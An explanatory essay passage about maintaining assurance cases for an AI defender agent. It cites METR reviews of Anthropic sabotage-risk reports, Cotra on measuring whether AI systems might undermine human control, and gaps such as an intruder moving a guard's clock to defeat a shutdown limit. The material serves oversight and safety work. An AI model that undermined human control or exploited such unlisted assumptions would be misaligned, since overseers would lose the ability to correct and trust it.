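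According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had earlier argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. This resembles a pre-agreed change plan. It saves a great deal of work if the scope is right, but somebody still has to check whether each new model falls within it.

### Objections and replies

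People who write an assurance case to get a system approved tend to look for evidence that supports approval. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case largely as paperwork.

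The company can reduce this bias by paying someone outside the project to argue that the agent is unacceptable. METR's reviews suggest that outsiders find weak steps, though a reviewer who depends on the developer's documents may miss what the developer left out. The company can also treat every reopened claim as unproven and withdraw the related powers until new evidence arrives. The maker then has a reason to produce the evidence quickly, and staff don't have to justify switching the agent to recommendations only.

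Keeping a case up to date doesn't help if its claims are badly worded. One property in the robot's case is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode. The formula that Abeywickrama and colleagues print requires only that at some point the radiation is at the warning level while the robot is in that mode. A robot that ignored nine warnings and reacted to the tenth would satisfy it. The plugin would recheck this formula faithfully after every edit. (The team's other tool does check the robot's response to every reading, which is a good argument for using two methods.)

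There are also no agreed thresholds. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that others could verify. A defender agent's requirements are easier to measure, but confidence that all of them hold can be lower than confidence in each one. If the company is 95% confident in each of R1, R2 and R3, its confidence that all three hold could be from 85% to 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. A rule that reopens the case when overall confidence falls below 95% could therefore reopen it even when every requirement has passed.

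A written case can't establish which threshold is right, but it lets people argue about a specific one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a point METR could raise only because Anthropic had set a threshold in writing.

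Most companies would probably object first to the cost. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research that found that maintaining safety cases is mostly manual, expensive and error-prone, and that engineers' estimates of what a change affects tend to be too pessimistic. Suppose the company spends 200 staff hours on the first version of its case and six hours on each weekly renewal. The renewals will take 312 hours in the first year, more than the original case.

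False alarms add to this workload. If the case has 12 monitored assumptions, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm in any week, false alarms will reopen at least one claim in about 11 weeks of the year. To manage the workload, the framework automates low-effort checks and reserves people's time for the most important claims. The company could also update the agent once a month, which would cut the time spent on renewals to 72 hours a year, but the agent would learn about new attacks more slowly.

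The hardest objection to answer is that some assumptions are never listed, and a change can't reopen a claim if no link connects them. For example, the guard's proof assumes that the guard's clock is right. If an intruder moves the clock forward by an hour, the last three shutdowns will appear to be more than 60 minutes old, and the guard will allow three more at once. CrowdStrike's checker had a similar weakness, because it relied on the same assumption about the data as the faulty rule.

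A cautious company could reopen every claim after any change it doesn't recognise. This is safer than guessing, but it brings back much of the work that the links were meant to save, and it doesn't help with changes that nobody notices.

The company could also test the assurance case. An independent tester would secretly make harmless changes on the range, such as moving the clock, renaming a server or altering the format of an alert, and check whether the right claims reopen. If they reopen for all 29 of 29 randomly chosen changes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the case misses fewer than 10% of such changes. This figure would cover only the kinds of change the tester thought of, but after each miss the company could add an assumption to the list before an attacker exploited it.
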